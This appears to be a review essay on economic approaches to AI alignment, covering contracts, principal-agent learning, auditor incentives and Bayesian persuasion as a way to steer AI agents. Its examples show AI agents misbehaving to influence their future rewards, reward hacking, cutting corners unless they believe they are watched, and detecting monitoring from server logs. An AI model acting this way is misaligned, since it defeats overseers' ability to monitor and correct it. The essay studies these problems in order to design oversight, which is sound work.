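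In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier safety research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same written contract would walk around the vase, because human contracts come with implied terms. The worker would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if they broke it.

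A stronger incentive can make such gaps worse. Suppose the robot earns k for each box it carries, a detour around the vase takes as long as carrying two boxes, and training has given the robot an aversion to breakage worth 3. With k = 1, the robot gives up 2 by taking the detour, so it goes around the vase. With k = 2, it would give up 4, so it breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result in economics that it can be better to weaken incentives on an easily measured task so that the agent doesn't neglect what is hard to measure. This is a serious problem for a model in which the human can always raise k.

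The human could revise the contract as problems appear. Zhang and colleagues propose something like this, with a neural network that produces the incentives and improves them according to how well the AI's behaviour matches human values. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent that expects a revision may try to influence it. In the example of fast and careful work, with λ = 0 and k = 0.3, careful work gives the AI 6 and fast work gives it 5. If one period of fast work led the human to raise k to 1, careful work would give the AI 13 from then on. By misbehaving, the AI would lose 1 in the first period and gain 7 in each later one.

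Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would instead have AI systems learn to predict what a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against an action when deciding whether to take it. They oppose building in a fixed list of norms, since breaking a vase might be fine if the boxes a robot is carrying hold urgently needed medical equipment. They also doubt that the external penalties people face, such as damages or exclusion, would transfer easily to AI. If they are right, the outside incentives ICSAP relies on won't be enough, and developers will have to change the AI's own objectives.

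Gillian Hadfield and 16 co-authors later applied the idea to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025). They define a contract as an action together with a reward function. A user proposes a contract by writing a prompt, and the model implicitly accepts or rejects it. They treat reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended, as a result of gaps in the contract. For example, a model may learn to write long answers because they score well.

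The participation constraint reflects the fact that a human agent can refuse a bad offer and take another job. Stanczak and colleagues count a model as rejecting the contract when it fails to converge on the desired output, so "accepting" means little here. They also warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally. Developers who see alignment as a contract to complete may overlook who gets to write it, and Stanczak and colleagues want the people affected to take part.

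### Contracts between learning agents

Two groups have built contracts and incentives into working systems, both using agents that learn from reward. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), which the 2025 version of the ICSAP paper cites, extends the standard principal-agent problem to a sequence of decisions. At each step the principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent chooses a hidden action. Unlike in ICSAP, payments reduce the principal's reward and the incentive constraint is explicit. The recommended action must give the agent at least as much as any other, counting the payment and everything it can expect later.

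Their algorithm alternates between the agent, which learns its best response to the current contracts, and the principal, which learns which action to recommend and calculates the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in a game of T steps this reaches an equilibrium within T + 1 rounds, if each party solves its own problem exactly. With approximate learning on randomly generated games, the principal came within 1–2% of the best achievable result. Even small approximation errors can matter, because the agent may make no effort if a payment is slightly below the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, paying 9.9 instead of 10 would get careless work. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding small extra payments to guard against this.

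They also tested contracts in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone. Self-interested agents don't learn to do this. With contracts, the agents matched the best possible total reward, and the principal gave them just over 30% of that total. New agents trained from scratch under the same contracts followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. Giving agents a fixed share of the total reward, on the same budget, worked much less well.

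This is good evidence that small, well-aimed payments can produce cooperation. But the agents were simple learners whose reward was a number, so the question of what to pay them in didn't arise. The principal could also see every action in the Coin Game, so there was no moral hazard.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, deal with monitoring directly. In their model, a solver is tempted to give a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to check it. Checking is costly, so the auditor needs an incentive too. Let Ω be the solver's gain from misbehaving and D the difference between its reward for good behaviour and its punishment when caught. In equilibrium,

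share of answers audited = Ω/D

share of good answers = (C − A)/(C + F)

where C is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, A the cost of an audit and F the penalty for a false alarm.

With Ω = 2 and D = 4, the auditor checks half the answers. If C = 10, A = 1 and F = 2, 75% of answers are good. When the punishment D is doubled to 8, the auditor checks only 25% of answers, and the share of good answers stays at 75%. The harsher punishment deters the solver at first, but then the auditor finds fewer errors and checks less often, until cheating is worthwhile again. Raising the auditor's reward C to 28 does help, increasing the share of good answers to 90%. Agarwal and colleagues add that learning systems may never settle at this equilibrium, and propose adjusting the rewards throughout training.

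They tried this with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had served the researchers' objective. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, while under fixed rewards they stayed at about 60%. Training the solver alone didn't help either, and when Agarwal and colleagues rewarded it for declining, it declined to answer almost every time.

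The incentives here are training rewards, so they changed the models rather than using goals the models already had. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, on tasks where running the code shows whether an answer is right. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong programs for 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% for a solver trained with an auditor under a fixed reward for correctness. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored below even the original model on the researchers' measure of value. The researchers had set the value of declining for the training problems, and it didn't suit the new ones.

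## Can a human align an AI by choosing what information it gets?

A contract requires a way to reward the AI. Bayesian persuasion avoids this requirement by changing only what the AI knows. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report the result truthfully.

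The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and makes no error in reasoning.

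This works because the judge would have acquitted at a 30% chance of guilt, so the prosecutor loses no convictions by convincing the judge that 40 defendants are certainly innocent. Doing so makes the remaining 60 look guiltier. The judge gains nothing from the test, because 70 of the 100 verdicts are correct, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

### A warning light for an AI

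Zhang and colleagues put a human in the prosecutor's place and an AI in the judge's. The human commits to a signal rule, which gives the probability of each signal for each possible state of the world. The AI sees a signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and takes the action best for itself. The human chooses the rule so that this action also serves human utility.

Suppose a company can watch only 30% of an AI agent's jobs, and the agent cuts corners unless it thinks the chance of being watched is at least 50%. If the company reveals nothing, the agent always cuts corners. If the company announces which jobs it is watching, the agent works properly on only those 30%. But if a warning light comes on for every watched job and for 3 in 7 of the others, the agent works properly on 60% of jobs.

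The largest share of jobs on which the human can get the agent to work properly is the starting probability of being watched divided by the agent's threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. An agent that behaves only when it is 90% sure of being watched will work properly on at most a third of its jobs. An agent that would cut corners even when it knew it was being watched can't be persuaded at all. So the method works only if the AI's own goal, assuming it has a stable one, makes it care about something the human knows.

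### Does it help to repeat the signal?

Zhang and colleagues propose doing this over and over. In round t, the AI's belief that the world is in state ω becomes

μ_t(ω) = π_t(s_t | ω) μ_(t−1)(ω) / Σ π_t(s_t | ω′) μ_(t−1)(ω′)

where s_t is the signal it receives, π_t is the human's rule and the sum runs over all possible states ω′. When the warning light comes on, the agent's belief that someone is watching is 0.3/(0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7), or 0.5. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected utility for itself, and the human chooses the rule with the highest expected utility for humans. The new belief is the starting point for the next round. Zhang and colleagues write that this leads to convergence, with a stable action and signal, but they don't prove it.

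The AI's beliefs will settle, but not necessarily where the human wants. They settle because a Bayesian's next belief is on average equal to its current one, and probabilities with this property always converge. In the example, the human can do nothing useful after one round. If the light is off, the agent is certain that nobody is watching, and if it is on, the agent is already working properly and more information could only change its mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender using the best signal never wants to generate further information.

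Sending a sequence of signals wouldn't help either. A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives in pieces or all at once, so any series of signals about one fixed fact is equivalent to a single combined signal, and the best single signal already gets 60% of defendants convicted. Repeating a test can lower that rate. If the prosecutor had to run the same test twice, with independent errors, the judge would convict only 43% of defendants. With three tests the rate would be 36%, and with more it would approach 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty.

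The human's equation also has a smaller problem. As printed, it evaluates a rule using the AI's belief after one particular signal. When the light is on, a rule that lights it only for watched jobs does as well as the best rule, because the agent works properly under both. The human has to average over all the signals a rule might produce, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do, to see that this rule gives 30% and the best rule gives 60%.

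Repeated signals do matter when the hidden fact changes over time. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2017 model by Jeffrey Ely in which the sender must balance persuading the receiver now against being able to persuade it later. Such a model would suit the Sociotechnical Game, where the world changes at every step, but the hidden fact is fixed in Zhang and colleagues' persuasion equations.

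They also matter when the receiver isn't Bayesian. Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that the prosecutor gains from a second step if the judge gives too little weight to the prior odds. If the judge takes the square root of the prior odds at every update, for example, the best single test leads to convictions in 76% of cases. If the prosecutor files an empty report first, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30% to about 40%, and a suitable test afterwards raises convictions to 87%. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the sender can gain by revealing the truth, then repeating it only if it is good news. A human could exploit an AI's errors in the same way, but so could anyone else who sends it messages.

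### What the human needs

The human has to be able to commit to a rule for when the light is on. The company would like to turn the light on even when it isn't watching, but if it could, the light would always be on and the agent would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where commitment is realistic, such as American prosecutors having to disclose material evidence that favours the accused and medical researchers registering trials before enrolling patients. A company could hand control of the light to a program whose code the AI can inspect, so this may be the easiest condition to meet. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can privately repeat a test and withhold the results can sometimes do as well as one who commits, and that no form of communication lets the sender do better.

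The human and the AI also have to start from the same beliefs. The best rule is very sensitive to any difference because it brings the agent exactly to its threshold. If the agent thinks the company watches 29% of jobs instead of 30%, the light raises its estimate to only 49%, and the agent cuts corners on every job. A cautious company could turn on the light for only a quarter of the unwatched jobs. The rule would then work even if the agent's starting estimate were as low as 20%, but the agent would work properly on 47.5% of jobs instead of 60%.

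Finally, the human has to know something that the AI doesn't, which is the hardest condition to meet when the AI is better informed than its user. If the agent can tell from server logs when someone is watching, the light gives it no new information and good behaviour falls back to 30%. People might keep an advantage on matters they control, such as their own plans or when they will inspect. But they would have little information with which to persuade an AI on a question of medicine or engineering that it understands better than they do. The method therefore gets weaker as AI systems become more capable, which is a serious limitation for an approach to alignment.

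### Do language models follow Bayes's rule?

More capable systems seem to be better Bayesians. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models, tested before any fine-tuning, updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities and occasionally matched the correct belief, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. This matters because persuasion only works if the AI acts on its updated belief.

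Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report the most encouraging results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and gave models the starting probability of each class and the exact odds of every test result. Without step-by-step reasoning, models ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, three open models came close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In harder worlds that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian's performance.

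So reasoning models can do Bayesian updating when someone states the odds. It is more doubtful that a human and a model share the same starting beliefs. Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related real-world events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A human who learns a model's beliefs in one conversation therefore can't assume it will start the next with the same ones.

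Language models have more trouble when the evidence is less explicit. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had them play judges hearing from the prosecution and the defence. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but still deviated from it even when the prompt told them to use Bayes's rule. In a test reported in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis saw 25 facts for it and 25 against. Its belief dropped to 0.51, whereas a Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. This is an extreme form of the error that makes Kobayashi's judge vulnerable to an empty report.

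### A small model advising larger ones

The first experiment on this part of the proposal came three months after the paper, from a team with some of the same members. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small "Advisor" to help a larger "Receiver" with mathematics and programming. The Advisor was either GPT-2 (124 million parameters) or Phi-2 (2.7 billion), and the Receivers had between 2.7 and 34 billion parameters.

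Another model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, wrote a set of hints for each problem, such as the known data, a method or a summary of the steps. The Advisor produced a short signal based on the hints. A program used this signal to update the probability of each hint, and the Receiver got a hint chosen using the updated probabilities. The baselines gave the Receiver no hint, all the hints, or one hint drawn without the Advisor's help. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by 11 Receivers on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

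| Test | No hint | All hints | One hint, no Advisor | GPT-2 as Advisor | Phi-2 as Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.3 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| MATH | 7.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval | 30.6 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 35.6 |

Bai and colleagues report gains relative to giving the Receiver one hint chosen without an Advisor. With GPT-2 as the Advisor, results improved by 9.5% on GSM8K, 22.6% on MATH and 13.7% on HumanEval. With Phi-2, they improved by 22.5%, 39.0% and 24.7%. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, a hint chosen without the Advisor led to worse results than no hint, so GPT-2's gain over no hint was only about two percentage points. On MATH, showing the Receiver every hint worked slightly better than using GPT-2.

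Choosing the right hint clearly helped, and the skill carried over to new problems. Advisors trained on easy MATH problems improved results on hard ones, and Advisors trained on one mathematics test improved results on the other. But some of the improvement over no hint probably came from Llama3-8B-Instruct, which wrote the hints and was better at mathematics than the other Receivers. When it was itself the Receiver, even Phi-2 as Advisor raised its GSM8K score only from 73.5% to 75.4%. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the Receiver isn't capable of the task.

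They also prove a bound on regret, which is how much worse the Advisor does over T rounds than if it had always used the best fixed signal rule. The bound grows in proportion to m^(3/2) √(T log T), where m is the number of possible responses. This is slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. But the bound is very loose for language models. With the constant from the proof, payoffs between 0 and 1, and just 1,000 possible responses, it guarantees nothing until after about seven trillion rounds. It also applies to a theoretical algorithm that differs from the one they trained.

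The experiment tests much less than the paper's title suggests. The method is a good way of choosing prompts, but the Advisor is a model and the measure is task accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human can align an AI with human values. It also leaves out the hard part of persuasion. The Receiver has no goal that conflicts with the Advisor's, because Bai and colleagues define its utility as the probability it gives to its own response, which it maximises by producing its most likely answer. The program also does the Bayesian updating for the Receiver.

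### Persuasion without a binding promise

In a second experiment, the persuader's interests do differ from the listener's. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-wrote with eight others, describes the experiment, in which one language model tries to persuade another to accept a proposal. In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. Bob thinks it has an 80% chance of success, but he would gain 1 if it worked and lose 5 if it failed. His expected gain is −0.2, so he should refuse.

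Alice could change Bob's mind by committing in advance to recommend vertical farming whenever it will work, and only some of the time when it won't. If she recommends it in 30% of the bad cases, her recommendation raises Bob's expected gain to 0.58. She could recommend it in up to 80% of the bad cases before he would do better to refuse. In the version by He and colleagues, the persuader makes no advance commitment and instead describes its own honesty during the conversation. For example, it might admit that it has an 80% chance of lying if a car is bad.

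They tested two versions of this strategy, one with explicit calculations and one in everyday language, against a simple appeal and classical rhetoric. Eight models acted as persuaders and five as listeners, in 100 scenarios. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and knew the odds and payoffs, listeners accepted 98% of the time with calculations and 83% with everyday language, versus 58% for the simple appeal and 56% for rhetoric. When neither side saw the odds and payoffs, everyday language did best at 96%, but the simple appeal alone reached 84%.

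He and colleagues concede that a listener has no reason to believe the persuader's account of its own honesty, and that backing it with another promise leads to an "infinite regress of skepticism". They argue that admitting to some dishonesty makes the account more believable. But the prompt for the version with calculations gave the persuader the odds and payoffs but not the true outcome, so the persuader couldn't have followed the rule it described. It recommended acceptance every time. A listener who understood this would have learned nothing from the message and refused. The 98% acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of gullibility than of rational persuasion.

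Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both speaker and listener, and the listener was briefed on Bayesian persuasion. Correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, incorrect ones 56%, and ones irrelevant to the decision 75%. So the listener noticed some errors, but the appearance of mathematics was nearly as persuasive as a valid argument. People may respond similarly. When 25 AI researchers compared the messages, they preferred the Bayesian strategies 63% of the time, and some said the calculations made the messages seem more authoritative even when they hadn't fully checked the math.

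This matters for trust between people and AI. A published signal rule isn't a lie, because the AI knows exactly how informative each signal is. But Zhang and colleagues also value persuasion for its "subtle yet effective steering of AI decisions", and subtlety is hard to reconcile with a method in which the receiver has to know the rule. They also expect a mutually beneficial relationship, yet in the warning-light example the agent does no better than if it had ignored the light. The agent would have good reason to look for other sources of information, and to doubt the company when the company had something important and true to say. He and colleagues warn that widespread use of such strategies could erode credibility over time. Their longest conversations lasted three rounds, probably too few for a listener to discover that a persuader's promises are empty.
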